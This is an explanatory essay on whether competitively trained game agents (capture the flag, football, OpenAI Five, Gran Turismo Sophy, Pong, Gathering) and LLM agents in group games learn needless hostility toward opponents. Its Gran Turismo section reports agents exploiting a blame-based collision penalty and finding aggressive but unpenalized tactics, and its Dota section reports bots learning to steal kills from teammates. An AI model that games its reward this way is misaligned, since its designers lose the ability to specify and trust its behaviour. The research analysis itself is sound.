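Jaderberg and colleagues also asked two professional game testers to look for weaknesses by playing as a team against two agents on a complex map that the agents had not trained on. After six hours of practice, the testers could win consistently. They had studied and mapped the agents' usual routes, and they talked to each other throughout so that they could capture flags while avoiding the agents. When the map changed every match, as it had in training, the testers won only 25% of matches and drew 6.3%. Professional testers won 30% of matches against the later agents with delayed reactions.

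The two testers beat the agents by avoiding them. Agents that cared more about tagging opponents than about flags would presumably have left their usual routes to hunt for the testers, but these agents kept to their routes predictably enough for the testers to plan around them. This is only slight evidence against a strong drive to attack, because agents with such a drive might also fail to look in the right place, and the testers' plan gave the agents few chances to tag anyone.

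### Football and attention to opponents

Capture the flag agents received a direct reward for tagging opponents, but the simulated footballers received none for acting on an opponent's body. In the 2019 football game, each player is a sphere with two arms and a box for a head. Liu and colleagues turned off contact between players to make fouls impossible, so players pass through one another. Researchers can't use this version to study knockdowns, but they can study how closely a player attends to its opponents.

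The four reward weights in this game also evolved. They covered scoring, conceding, moving towards the ball, and sending it towards the goal. The weight on conceding fell towards zero early in training and rose again near the end, once the agents had learned to attack. In capture the flag, the penalty for opponents' captures and the defense of the home base also grew late in training. In both games, the agents' concern about the other team's success increased when it had become useful for winning. We might have expected a different order if competition bred hostility early and for its own sake, although these weights measure only what training rewarded.

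Liu and colleagues then asked how much a player's actions depend on each thing it can see. They took a moment from a match, replaced the position of one object with other possible positions, and measured how far the probabilities of the player's actions changed. They call this *counterfactual policy divergence*. The size of the change is the Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D(P‖Q) = Σₐ P(a) ln[P(a)/Q(a)],

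where Q(a) is the probability of action a before the change and P(a) is its probability afterwards. Suppose a player would shoot with probability 0.9 and pass with probability 0.1. If moving a defender changes these to 0.5 each, the divergence is 0.5 ln(0.5/0.9) + 0.5 ln(0.5/0.1), or about 0.51. If they change only to 0.8 and 0.2, it is about 0.04, and if they stay the same it is 0. The real players choose from a continuous range of movements, but the idea is the same.

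The ball affected the players most. The positions of other players began to matter more after about 5 billion training steps, when the agents stopped simply running at the ball. From then until about 20 billion steps, the teammate's position gained influence faster than either opponent's. Liu and colleagues conclude that players learned to use a teammate first and to attend to opponents later.

A staged test in simulated football confirmed that teamwork grew with training. A player had the ball, with two opponents in front and a teammate on one side. After 5 billion steps, the player's team completed 0 passes in 100 trials with the teammate on one side and 31 with the teammate on the other, while opponents made 100 and 90 interceptions. After 80 billion steps, the team completed 76 and 56 passes, and opponents made only 24 and 27 interceptions. The player had learned to use its teammate to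 get the ball past the opponents.

Liu and colleagues reported the same kind of measurement for the 2021 game with humanoid players. After about five hours of training, the ball's position had 40 times as much influence on a player's actions as the teammate's position, and 700 times as much as either opponent's. By the end of training, those ratios had fallen to less than 5 and to 10. The teammate's influence therefore went from about 17 times an opponent's to a little over twice.

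To target an opponent, a player has to respond to where the opponent is. In the first hours, opponents' positions made almost no difference to what a player did, so any collisions were very probably accidents. The later figures are consistent with targeting, but they don't suggest that players were preoccupied with opponents, since a teammate still mattered more. The measure doesn't show the direction of the response, so a player that swerves to avoid a defender could have the same score as one that swerves to hit him.

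It is also an average over the whole pitch. The pitches measured between 400 and 1,400 square metres, so a random spot is within two metres of a given player only about 1% to 3% of the time. Most comparisons therefore involve an opponent some distance away, and the average could easily hide a strong reaction at close range. To look for deliberate knockdowns, researchers could repeat the measurement with opponents placed only within reach and record whether the player moved towards them or away.

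Players come into close contact in this version because their bodies can collide and there are no fouls. They learned to stay upright when pushed and to fight for the ball at close quarters. Some of what looks aggressive may come from recordings of human footballers, which the agents learned to imitate before playing football. About 8% of the clips contained movements such as goalkeepers' dives, slide tackles and players getting up after rough play. Liu and colleagues included these partly so that agents could recover from falls. An agent that makes a sliding tackle in a match could have learned the movement from those clips and kept it during later training because it won the ball.

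Liu and colleagues also probed these players' networks. They could tell whether the player or its teammate was closest to the ball more easily from the network's internal state than from its raw input, which suggests that training had made this information more prominent. Whether a teammate had fallen was easier to read from the raw input, and they suggest this may matter less to what the player does. A fallen opponent would be a more revealing case, because if players had learned to value knocking opponents over, we would expect their networks to represent clearly whether an opponent was down. However, the networks might also represent this because a fallen opponent leaves a gap to attack.

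The researchers could predict the future course of play more accurately from the networks of better players. This held within one population at different stages of training and across populations trained by different methods. Knowing what an opponent will do next helps a player get past it, so we should expect a good team to represent its opponents in detail, whatever its attitude toward them.

When a whole population learns at once, players may pay more attention to opponents because the opponents have become more dangerous or because the players have become skilled enough to respond to them, and it is hard to tell which. The training schedule in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams* (2025) would make this easier to work out, because attackers and defenders learn in turn. While one side trains, its opponents come from a fixed pool of earlier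 policies, and the sides switch once the learner's score, based on wins and draws, passes a threshold. Researchers could measure the influence of opponents' positions throughout each turn. An increase while the pool stayed the same would come from the learner's own progress, and a jump when a new opponent joined the pool would point to that opponent's new behavior.

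## Matches against people: Dota 2 and team racing

Human players can describe what it was like to play against an agent, unlike the opponents it trained against. In 2018 and 2019, OpenAI Five played Dota 2 against professional teams and then against anyone who signed up. In 2021, Gran Turismo Sophy raced against four of the world's best Gran Turismo players. To understand what these people noticed, we need to know what the agents were trained to do, and the two projects took nearly opposite approaches to rivals. OpenAI's reward counted an enemy's setback as a gain, while Sony AI's penalized its cars for hitting any other car.

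### The price of a kill

Each of the ten players in Dota 2 controls a character called a hero, who grows stronger by collecting gold and experience. A hero that dies comes back after a delay, so a kill removes an opponent for a while and usually enriches the killer. With some 20,000 decisions to a 45-minute game, the designers relied on reward shaping, choosing the amounts once, from their own knowledge of the game, and changing little afterwards. Berner and colleagues list every rewarded event. These matter most for dealings between the teams:

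| Event | Reward | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Winning the game | 5 | Every hero on the team |
| Destroying an enemy tower | 2.25 to 4.5 | Every hero on the team |
| Gaining gold | 0.006 per unit | The hero |
| Gaining experience | 0.002 per point | The hero |
| Falling from full health to none | −2 | The hero |
| Dying | −1 | The hero |
| Killing an enemy hero | −0.6 | The killer |

The last entry is negative because a kill already brings a lot of gold and experience, and the designers wanted to lower the total.

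OpenAI (2018) subtracted the enemy team's average reward "to prevent the agents from finding positive-sum situations". Two teams rewarded for leaving each other alone would not learn to play Dota. If every hero on both sides gathered 1,000 gold, each would earn 1,000 × 0.006 = 6 without the subtraction, which is more than the reward for winning. After the subtraction, each earns 6 − 6 = 0, and an agent can earn reward only if its team does better than the enemy.

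Suppose now that a hero kills an enemy and gains 300 gold and 400 experience. (Both amounts are invented for the example, and health lost in the fight is left out.) The killer earns

300 × 0.006 + 400 × 0.002 − 0.6 = 2.0,

and the victim earns −1. Averaged over five heroes, that is 0.4 for one team and −0.2 for the other. What each agent finally receives depends on the team spirit τ:

| Team spirit | Killer | Each teammate of the killer | Victim | Each teammate of the victim |
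|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.2 | 0.2 | −1.4 | −0.4 |
| 0.3 | 1.72 | 0.32 | −1.16 | −0.46 |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | −0.6 | −0.6 |

The ten rewards in every row add up to zero. In the first row, it matters a great deal who lands the final blow, and the bots at first learned to steal kills from each other, according to downes.ca's *OpenAI built gaming bots that can work as a team*. In the last row, it makes no difference who kills or who dies.

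The subtraction also makes a kill rewarding even without gold or experience. Such a kill gives the killer −0.6, or −0.12 for each member of the team at full team spirit, so a team that counted only its own rewards would avoid it. But the victim's death lowers the enemy average by 0.2, so each attacker gains a net 0.2 − 0.12 = 0.08, plus more for any health the victim lost in the fight.

This incentive weakened as a game went on. The designers multiplied every reward except the one for the final result by 0.6 for each ten minutes played, because heroes become so powerful late in the game that the last minutes would otherwise dominate training. After 40 minutes the factor is 0.6⁴, or about 0.13, so the kill that was worth 0.6 to each attacker at the start is worth about 0.08, while winning is still worth 5.

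Killing opponents is useful enough in Dota 2 that agents seem to learn it even without these extra rewards. In a small-scale experiment, Berner and colleagues rewarded agents only for the final result. These agents reached a skill rating of 155, on a scale where random play scores 0 and a hand-written program about 100. They played the opening poorly, but after watching their games, the researchers thought the agents had learned to coordinate fights towards the end.

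### Professionals, then everyone

OpenAI Five's record against strong human teams improved quickly between August 2018 and April 2019.

| Date | Opponents | Games won | Games lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2018 | Five top players and commentators, in a public benchmark match | 2 | 1 |
| August 2018 | Team Secret | 1 | 2 |
| August 2018 | paiN Gaming and a team of Chinese stars, at The International | 0 | 2 |
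| October 2018 | Team Lithium | 3 | 0 |
| January 2019 | SG Esports | 4 | 0 |
| February 2019 | Alliance | 3 | 0 |
| April 2019 | OG, the world champions | 2 | 0 |

The loss in the benchmark match came after the audience had deliberately picked bad heroes for the agents, OpenAI (2018) reported the next day. All these games were restricted, and even the final version of the agents could play only 17 of Dota 2's 117 heroes.

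After the match with OG, OpenAI opened the system to the public for four days. It played 7,257 competitive games against 3,193 teams and won 99.4% of them. Twenty-nine teams beat it a total of 42 times. The agents did not learn during the event, so people could repeat whatever had worked, but the first human win still took about 459 games, according to WIN.gg's *OpenAI bots defeat thousands of human teams in OpenAI Arena*.

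The human team abandoned 3,140 of the 7,215 games the agents won, sometimes before play had properly begun. Excluding those games, the agents still won 99% (4,075 of 4,117). The professionals surrendered in 7 of the 15 games they lost in the table above. These early endings matter little for measuring how often the agents win, but unneeded harm should be easiest to see once a game is decided, and these games had little or no play after that point.

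### Aggression, sacrifice and pressure

People most often described OpenAI Five as "aggressive". Engadget's *AI defeated a top-tier 'Dota 2' esports team*, relaying a report in The Verge, attributes the win over OG to "aggressive and unconventional methods". Its examples are paying to revive dead heroes at once, early in the game, and picking valuable heroes. Both are ways of spending resources sooner than people usually would, rather than things a player does to an opponent. Berner and colleagues noticed the same habit in how readily the agents used up items and slow-recharging abilities that human players tend to save for a better moment.

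Other descriptions do concern how the agents treated their opponents. OpenAI observed that the agents repeatedly gave up the side of the map they could hold most easily in order to control the side their opponents could hold most easily, which forced fights onto ground the other team found harder to defend. The agents also ambushed players who had strayed too far forward, and grouped up to take towers before the other side could organize. These are all standard ways to put pressure on opponents. Blitz, a commentator and former professional, said it had taken him eight years of play to learn the first tactic, and that he learned it only because a professional team told him about it.

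Berner and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' style is hard to analyze rigorously and that the shaped reward probably influenced it. They report only human players' impressions. Early versions sought large group fights at the expense of gathering resources and could not recover if the other team avoided them. Later versions pressed hard when well ahead, but when behind they avoided fights and collected gold. They also attacked with badly wounded heroes more often than a cautious person would, apparently judging well when the risk was worth taking. If these impressions are right, the agents became more selective about fighting as they became stronger, which is what we would expect if they fought in order to win, since agents that fought for its own sake should have kept fighting when behind.

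Blitz also said that playing the team felt like facing "five selfless players that know a good general strategy". Sheever, a commentator who played alongside agents in an exhibition game, said that "my Viper gave his life for me at some point", referring to a hero controlled by an agent. OpenAI took such experiences as a hopeful sign that it could turn a competitive system into a cooperative one, since the agents had never trained with human teammates. A more modest explanation, based on the last row of the kill table, is that at full team spirit an agent's own death reduces its reward exactly as much as a teammate's death does, so it has no reason to put its own hero first. As with the capture-the-flag agents, their good teamwork does not show how they treated opponents.

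Some of what people took for attitude was separate from the agents' learned play. The Game Haus (2019) describes the agents "trash talking" by announcing their chance of winning in the public chat, starting at over 80% within minutes and rising past 99%. A message went out whenever the estimate crossed some threshold. The estimate came from a small network that the researchers had attached to the agents to study what they had learned, and none of the agents' rewards were related to chat.

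That same estimate is one of the few measurements of how the agents' treatment of their opponents related to winning. About five minutes into the first game against OG, the human team killed several of the agents' heroes in quick succession and the estimate dropped. At about 18 minutes the agents killed three human heroes in a row and gathered in the middle of the map, and the estimate rose to 95%. By the agents' own estimate, then, those three kills were useful for winning. The kill count was a much poorer guide to who would win. The Register (2019) reports that OG led by 19 kills to 16 at 18 minutes, and quotes OG's Johan Sundstein as saying "I thought we had game one for sure".

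Another moment in that game looks more like excess. All five agents were attacking a tower when a few human players arrived to save it, and most of the agents chased them a fair distance away just before the tower fell. Berner and colleagues used similar small networks to predict whether each agent would help destroy a given building, and the prediction fell for the agents in the chase. The chase may have been good play, since it drove off the defenders. Every hero on the team also collects the reward for a tower, wherever the hero is on the map, so an agent could leave to chase people without losing the reward it expected from the building. The estimated chance of winning at the start and end of the chase is missing. Researchers who logged that estimate for every pursuit and every kill could identify the ones that did the agents no good, but nobody seems to have tried.

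The clearest account of gratuitous treatment in these matches describes humans doing it to bots. At The International in 2018, both human teams spent some time trapping the bots in positions the bots had not learned to escape. PC Gamer's *Open AI bots fall to human Dota 2 players at The International* calls this "griefing", gamers' slang for spoiling someone else's game on purpose. But a trapped hero is out of the fight, so the trapping may have helped the humans win as well as amused them.

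### Racing, where the rules protect the rival

In Dota 2, a player may do anything to an opponent that the game allows. Motor racing has stewards, human judges who review incidents and can penalize a driver for causing a collision. In Gran Turismo, a penalized car must slow to 100 km/h in certain zones until it has served its penalty. A little accidental contact is acceptable, but the rules are ambiguous beyond that, and stewards weigh the context, including how the contact affected the other car's race.

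Wurman and colleagues first had to get their agent to compete. When rewarded only for progress along the track, an agent behind a fast car learned to follow it, because following earned good progress without the risk of a crash. So they added a reward for gaining ground on a nearby rival, with an equal penalty for falling back. Like the subtraction in Dota 2, this rewards an agent equally for slowing the other side down and for speeding up, so shoving a rival onto the grass would earn the reward. But the reward counted only rivals less than 40 metres ahead or 20 metres behind. The agent gained nothing from a rival's setbacks outside that range, while a Dota 2 agent was rewarded for an enemy's death anywhere on the map.

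The designers then penalized the agent for collisions. They first tried to set the penalty according to blame, as stewards do, but the more accurately they tried to model blame, the more aggressive the stewards and test drivers found the agent. Wurman and colleagues do not explain this. Perhaps any formula for fault leaves some collisions unpenalized, and an agent that practices for tens of thousands of hours finds them. For the final races, the designers switched to a cruder rule and penalized the agent for every collision, whoever caused it. They added a second penalty for running into a car from behind, which grew with the square of the difference in speed, so the penalty for a hit at a difference of 10 metres per second was 25 times as large as for one at 2.

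That was enough for two of the three tracks. On the third, the very fast Circuit de la Sarthe, collisions were harder to avoid, and raising the general penalty made the agent drive very timidly. The designers instead added a penalty for collisions they considered unsporting. It applied when the agent rear-ended or sideswiped an opponent on a straight, and to any collision in a bend unless an opponent had hit the agent from behind.

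To see what each choice contributed, Wurman and colleagues trained variants and raced each of them, four cars against four, against copies of the final agent. Over ten races of seven laps, they recorded the team score and the number of "questionable collisions", a rough proxy for the incidents a steward might punish. Removing parts of the collision penalty made the agent notably more aggressive, and the stewards and test drivers judged these variants much too unsportsmanlike. An agent trained only against the game's own slow computer drivers also became too aggressive, while one trained against aggressive opponents became less competitive. Because the agent was penalized for every collision regardless of fault, it could protect itself from cars that crashed into it only by keeping away from them.

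The restraint of the agent that raced in public came partly from its rewards and partly from human selection. Training produced thousands of slightly different policies, and a committee reviewed test results, plots and videos to choose a few that were both competitive and well behaved. Test drivers then raced against these finalists, and their opinions counted in the decision. We therefore cannot assume that another training run with the same rewards would produce an equally restrained agent.

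### Four cars against four drivers

In the first team event, on 2 July 2021, four copies of Gran Turismo Sophy competed against four leading Japanese drivers in three races. Points ranged from 10 for first place to 1 for eighth, and the race at Sarthe counted double. The humans won 86 to 70. Sony AI then enlarged the network, adjusted the training and the rewards, and improved the mixture of opponents. The agents won the rematch on 21 October 104 to 52.

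Sarthe was the roughest of the October races. The stewards gave the agents two penalties for excessive contact, and the humans one penalty and two warnings. This is better evidence about conduct than anything from the Dota 2 matches, because independent judges applied the same rules to both sides. The agents had one more penalty than the humans but one fewer intervention overall, and with so few incidents neither difference means much. In 2026, Sony AI said sportsmanship distinguished the agent from earlier milestones. The stewards' decisions support a more modest claim, that in one hard race the agent behaved about as well as leading human drivers.

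Wurman and colleagues got more evidence almost by accident. For the crowded standing start at Sarthe, they had chosen a policy that their test drivers found acceptable, and the cars switched to a slightly more competitive one after 2,100 metres. In a friendly rematch straight afterwards, the cars kept the starting policy for the whole race, and the results were similar. One race can't settle the question, but the cars may not have needed the more competitive policy to win that day.

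The drivers' comments date from July, when they had won. Takuma Miyazono spoke of "a kind of friendly rivalry", and Tomoaki Yamanaka said there was a lot to learn from the agent. Both remarks are pleasant, but neither describes how it felt to be passed by the agent.

The agent learned to block rivals and to spoil the slipstream for a car behind, which went unpenalized because no cars touched. It also fought hard to pass opponents who were about to serve a penalty, when an experienced driver would wait a moment and pass without a fight. The designers describe this as a strategic weakness, and it is one of the few clear cases in either game of an agent fighting a rival harder than it needed to in order to win. The reward is enough to explain this, since passing earned points immediately and the agent had not learned to wait.

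The general collision penalty was also the same whether the other car wobbled or left the track. Stewards consider that difference, but the agent's collision penalties depended only on contact and, in a rear-end collision, speed. The agent had learned to avoid contact with human opponents, which usually protects them but is different from learning to avoid harming them.

### A match that has not been played

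In November 2025, Elon Musk proposed that Grok 5, a model from his company xAI, play the best human League of Legends team in 2026. League of Legends is a five-a-side game much like Dota 2. Sheep Esports (2025) reported that T1, the reigning world champions, accepted within the day and that a co-founder of the game's publisher offered to talk. The match does not appear to have taken place.

According to Sheep Esports' *Grok 5 wants to face the best LoL team* (2025), Grok would see the game only through a camera, with its reactions and clicks limited to average human speed, and would learn the game by reading and experimenting. OpenAI Five, by contrast, read the state of the game directly and reacted in 217 milliseconds on average. An agent that learned the way Grok was meant to might never have had a reward for enemy deaths built into it, so its treatment of opponents would be harder to trace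 to a table of reward values. It would also have read about how people behave in the game, including when they behave badly.

### What people reveal and win rates conceal

Matches with people reveal some behavior that doesn't appear in self-play. Eight copies of Gran Turismo Sophy might get through the first corners at Sarthe fairly smoothly, because they all brake and turn at about the same moment. With human drivers in the race, the start was always chaotic, with a fair amount of bumping. This is a larger version of the problem of the driver who brakes early. A team that seemed considerate through years of self-play could still cause such collisions in its first minute with unfamiliar drivers.

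People also judge agents by expectations that no reward function included. The stewards and test drivers could reject a policy as unsporting even when it scored well, which is how the designers discovered that their model of blame had failed. Nobody could reject a policy this way in OpenAI's matches. Dota 2 has no rule against needless roughness, so the players' impressions appeared in interviews rather than in the table of results.

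The results contain almost no information about conduct. A team that kills an opponent five more times after the game is safe records the same win as a team that goes straight for the last building. Comparing win rates with and without the behavior would help, but at OpenAI Five's level this takes a great many games. Suppose a gentler version won 99.0% of its games with the public instead of 99.4%. To have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level, OpenAI would have needed about 7,800 games with each version, which is more than the whole four-day event provided. Win rates can change more when opponents are evenly matched, as copies of the same agent are by construction, so copies make better opponents than the public for this comparison.

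## Experiments that vary the reward or the grouping

A match between finished teams can show that agents treat opponents roughly, but not which part of their training caused this. To find the cause, researchers have to change one condition, train new agents and compare the results. The clearest such experiments use games far simpler than Dota 2, and the first two have no teams.

### Pong, from contest to partnership

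In Pong, each player slides a paddle up and down to return a ball. Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2015), in *Multiagent Cooperation and Competition with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained two agents to play against each other, each with its own network and only the screen as input. A player that missed the ball always received −1. The researchers varied ρ, the reward its opponent received for scoring, in steps from +1 (the ordinary game) to −1, where both players lose equally whenever the ball goes out.

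This amounts to varying the strength of spite built into the reward. Suppose a player's own payoff is −1 for each ball it misses. Then

u_A − λu_B = −(A's misses) + λ(B's misses),

so ρ is the same quantity as λ, and a negative ρ amounts to regard for the other player.

After 12.5 million training steps, each pair played ten games.

| ρ | Paddle hits per point | Wall bounces per hit | Frames before serving |
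|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.15 | 0.87 | 114 |
| 0.75 | 7.58 | 0.83 | 129 |
| 0.5 | 6.93 | 0.64 | 148 |
| 0.25 | 4.49 | 1.11 | 276 |
| 0 | 4.31 | 0.78 | 408 |
| −0.25 | 5.21 | 0.60 | 449 |
| −0.5 | 6.20 | 0.38 | 433 |
| −0.75 | 409.50 | 0.02 | 592 |
| −1 | 654.66 | 0.01 | 393 |

The competing agents at one end of the table served quickly and hit angled shots off the walls. The fully cooperative agents at the other end sent the ball straight across, and sometimes both settled at the top edge of the screen and kept a rally going almost indefinitely. Only some rallies reached that state, which is why the last two averages for paddle hits have standard deviations above 500.

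Rallies became long only at ρ = −0.75, rather than lengthening gradually between the two ends. At −0.5, the players already had a moderate shared interest in keeping the ball in play, since each lost half a point when its opponent missed, but rallies were still slightly shorter than in the ordinary game.

The row for ρ = 0 is the most interesting for unneeded harm, because a player there gains nothing when its opponent misses. These agents still hit nearly as many angled shots as the fully competitive ones. They may do so to protect themselves, since a player risks missing for as long as the ball is in play, and an opponent's miss ends that risk without a penalty. The player that scored also decides when to serve, and these agents had learned not to. Their 408-frame wait is about how long it takes for an occasional random action to restart the game. The wall count is a crude measure, though,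 because the ball often bounces off a wall on its way from the serve, which inflates the figure when rallies are short. The peak at 0.25 is therefore probably not a peak in aggression.

Lowering ρ from 1 to 0 also halves the total size of the rewards, so a weaker learning signal could explain some of the weak play in the middle of the table. In a revised version under the same title, Tampuu, Matiisen and colleagues (2017) rescaled the rewards so that every scheme gave an equally strong signal. They still describe a progression from competitive to collaborative play.

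### Scarce apples and a beam

In Gathering, the apple game from *Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning in Sequential Social Dilemmas*, an agent can remove its rival from play by hitting it twice with a beam, whereas Pong players can affect each other only through the ball. The researchers varied how long the rival stayed out and how long an apple took to grow back. They trained agents for 40 million steps under each combination, then divided the number of times an agent fired by the time both agents were in play.

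Agents became highly aggressive when apples grew back slowly or a tagged rival was removed for a long time, and less aggressive when apples were plentiful or removal was brief. The paper plots the firing rates but doesn't list them. The differences appeared early in training and mostly lasted. When the firing rate changed with further learning, it almost always rose.

A made-up example shows why both conditions matter. Suppose an agent can pick at most 20 apples in 100 steps. If 50 grow in that time, two agents pick 20 each, and removing one doesn't help the other. If only 20 grow, they get about 10 each, while an agent alone gets all 20. Removing the rival for 100 steps is then worth 10 apples, but removing it for 10 steps is worth only one, which may not make up for the time spent aiming.

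The researchers also varied how much weight the agents gave to future rewards. Agents that gave them more weight fired more, except when apples were very abundant. This is good evidence that tagging was a means to something else. The apples gained by tagging come later, so an impatient agent has less reason to tag, whereas an agent that valued the hit itself would be rewarded immediately.

Agents with larger networks also fired more, but greater capability does not always make agents more hostile. In Wolfpack, a second game in the same paper, two wolves get more reward for catching their prey together, and larger networks made agents more cooperative. Hitting a moving rival is harder to learn than picking apples, and hunting together is harder to learn than hunting alone. In each game, the larger network seems to have helped agents learn the harder skill that was rewarded.

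Some of the firing may have been defensive. When the researchers matched aggressive agents with peaceful ones, most of the social dilemmas they found had the payoffs of a Prisoner's Dilemma. An aggressive agent kept removing a peaceful one, while two aggressive agents took turns removing each other, so each had some time alone with the apples. An agent could therefore have a reason to fire even if both would have done better at peace. Pairing the trained agents with a rival that never fires would show how much of their aggression depended on being under attack.

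### Teams with something to gain from each other

Neither game can show the effect of grouping. Radke, Larson and Brecht (2022), in *Exploring the Benefits of Teams in Multiagent Learning*, divided 30 agents into teams in a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. Cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises its partner's by b, while defecting changes neither. Each agent played with partners drawn at random from all the teams, including its own, and saw only the partner's team number. Every agent received the average payoff of its team.

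With five teams of six and a cost of 1, agents quickly learned to cooperate with teammates. They defected on everyone else when the benefit was 2, but cooperated with outsiders too when it was 5. The teams and the way they shared reward were the same in both cases, so belonging to different teams was not enough to make agents defect on each other.

The team reward explains why agents help teammates, since an agent that gives up 1 to give a teammate 5 leaves its team 4 better off. It doesn't explain why they help outsiders, because in any single round the agent's team loses 1 and the benefit goes to another team, however large b is. In a second paper, *The Importance of Credo in Multiagent Learning* (Radke, Larson and Brecht, 2022), the researchers suggest that encounters with teammates strongly reinforced cooperation and that sharing rewards made the learning signal less noisy. If they are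 right, the agents learned a habit of helping teammates and extended it to outsiders.

That second paper varied how widely agents shared their rewards. Each agent received

R = ψ(own payoff) + φ(team average) + ω(population average),

with the three weights adding up to 1. There were 25 agents in five teams, and for the comparison below the benefit was 5 and the cost 1.

| What the agent's reward counted | Towards teammates | Towards outsiders |
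|---|---|---|
| Own payoff only | Defected | Defected |
| Team average only | Cooperated | Almost all cooperated |
| Population average only | Cooperated | Cooperated |

Agents in the first row still saw each partner's team number, but it did not affect how they acted. This is only weak evidence that a label without a shared reward produces no favoritism, because agents that defect on everybody cannot show a preference. Agents in the second row, which were rewarded only for their team, learned to cooperate in only five of the nine combinations of cost and the chance of meeting a teammate.

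Radke and colleagues also used Cleanup, a game in which six agents share an orchard whose apples grow only if somebody cleans a river. The agents can punish each other with a beam, as in Gathering, but they rarely did. Two teams of three, or three teams of two, collected more reward than six agents who shared everything. With three teams, however, one team usually exploited the other two. Both of its members picked apples, while each of the other teams supplied one cleaner. Counting beam shots would not reveal this exploitation, because it involved no attacks.

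Changing the grouping also changes how easily agents learn, which can be mistaken for a change in how they treat opponents. Radke, Larson and colleagues (2023) showed in *Towards a Better Understanding of Learning with Multiagent Teams* that having a few teammates helps an agent discover useful actions that bring it no direct reward. In a game with four locations, a lone agent earned 25.2% of the best possible reward and a pair earned 66.5%. But as a team grows, its average reward depends less on what any one member does, and in Cleanup, results tended to get worse with more than four teammates. If a large team neglects or bothers outsiders, the reason may be that its members failed to learn anything better.

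### Parochial altruism

People often make sacrifices to help members of their own group while being hostile to outsiders, a combination called *parochial altruism*. Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016), in *Parochial Altruism*, call its two halves "in-group love" and "out-group hate" and trace the idea that they evolved together to Darwin. Parochial altruism is a puzzle for evolutionary theory because an individual would do better by avoiding both the sacrifice of helping and the risk of fighting.

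Choi and Bowles (2007), in *The Coevolution of Parochial Altruism and War*, simulated 20 groups of 26 adults each. Individuals could be altruistic or not, and parochial or tolerant. An altruist paid 0.01 to produce a benefit of 0.02 shared by the whole group, so it got back less than a tenth of what it spent. In every generation each group met another. If the meeting was peaceful, tolerant members gained from exchange with tolerant members of the other group, and parochial members gained nothing. The probability of a hostile meeting was

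1 − (tolerant share of group 1)(tolerant share of group 2),

which is 75% if half of each group is tolerant.

Only parochial altruists fought. The chance that a hostile meeting became a war equalled the difference between the two groups' shares of fighters. If 60% of one group and 40% of the other were parochial altruists, there was a 20% chance of war. A war killed 14% of the fighters on both sides. If the stronger side won, it also killed some of the losing group's survivors, and the winners' offspring took the empty places. The share of survivors killed was 2.5 times the difference in fighter shares, or half of them in this example.

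Selection within a group worked against both altruism and parochialism. The two traits could spread only together, because groups with many parochial altruists won wars and replaced their neighbors. The simulated population spent most of its time in one of two states. In one, nearly everyone was tolerant and selfish. In the other, about two-thirds were parochial altruists and three-quarters of meetings between groups were hostile. The population could switch from the peaceful state to the warlike one in fewer than 200 generations.

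The model is now contested even for humans. Böhm, Glowacki and colleagues (2025), in *Untangling altruism and parochialism in human intergroup conflict*, report that most scholars find its genetic interpretation implausible because of its added assumptions. A cultural version, in which people's preferences change within a lifetime or a few generations, remains open. To test it, they describe a person's preferences as

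u = x + αxᵢ + γxₒ,

where x is the person's own payoff, xᵢ a group member's and xₒ an outsider's. A negative γ is out-group hate. A γ that is positive but smaller than α is only a preference for one's own side. In an experiment with 193 fans of two rival German football clubs, both kinds of preference helped predict who would pay to benefit their own side at the other's expense. Yet across all five of their studies, 94% of the measurements fell into categories that stop short of strong parochialism.

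Team-trained game agents only partly meet the model's conditions. Capture the flag had some *selection between groups*, since agents survived by winning as part of a team. But selection replaced individual agents rather than whole teams, and teammates changed from match to match. *Fighting* is much less harmful to game agents than in the model, since a tagged player or a dead hero soon returns. *Peaceful exchange* is missing from a zero-sum match, and OpenAI deliberately removed the chance for both sides to gain in Dota 2. Without such exchange, tolerance brings no benefit that agents would lose by being hostile.

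More basically, altruism in the model needs war because selfish members of a group do better than generous ones. A strict team reward removes that advantage by giving all teammates the same reward. Agents can learn to help one another without any enemy, as they did in the Prisoner's Dilemma, so their teamwork is no reason to expect hostility. The model is more relevant to the games that Radke and colleagues used, which have several teams and allow exchanges that benefit both sides. Agents in those games were friendlier to outsiders when exchange was worth more, which is the direction the model would predict, although they learned from reward and there was no selection between teams.

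### Group labels and language models

Most of the recent experiments on group bias use language models. They follow a design that Henri Tajfel introduced in 1970, in which people sorted into meaningless groups still favored their own. Language models are trained on a great deal of human writing about rival groups, so a model that favors its own side may be repeating a human pattern. If so, its bias would be weak evidence of how competition affects an agent that learns from scratch.

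In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) tested 18 models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Eight agents in two arbitrarily named groups played ten rounds. In each round, every agent divided ten points between a groupmate and an outsider. Each agent then made separate decisions under controlled conditions. Favoritism is the number of points given to the groupmate minus the number given to the outsider. Chen also replaced the real history with scripted ones, in which each group favored itself, everyone divided the points equally, or the agent's own group favored the other.

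| Model | Effect of label, giving is free | Effect of label, giving is costly | Groups favored themselves | Everyone shared equally | Own group favored the other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.23 | 1.84 | 5.97 | 1.15 | −5.04 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.57 | 2.25 | 8.96 | 0.24 | −9.01 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.00 | 0.01 | 5.61 | 0.02 | −6.72 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.00 | −0.08 | 0.83 | 0.00 | −3.23 |

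The first two columns of numbers show how much favoritism a label added when there was no history. For some models, the label added a lot when giving took no points from the agent, and much less when the agent could keep points for itself. The other three columns show favoritism after a scripted history, when the agent could also keep points for itself. Most models did what they had seen their group do, even when it meant favoring the other side. Opus 5.5 copied generosity towards outsiders more readily than favoritism towards its own group.

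Chen concludes that the models conform to observed behavior and have no fixed loyalty to a group. The scripted histories support this well, since the 11 stronger OpenAI models favored an outsider who had been generous over a groupmate who had been stingy. But the size of the effects depends on wording. Rewriting the prompt in plain prose removed the effect of real history on GPT-4.1 mini. Chen makes the strong form of the claim for only nine models.

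The experiment measures favoritism better than hostility. Agents could withhold points from an outsider but could not destroy any, so a low gift may mean indifference. In a test that does bear on hostility, the other group excluded, blamed and robbed the agent's group for five rounds. Favoritism then rose in some models and fell in others, with no general effect.

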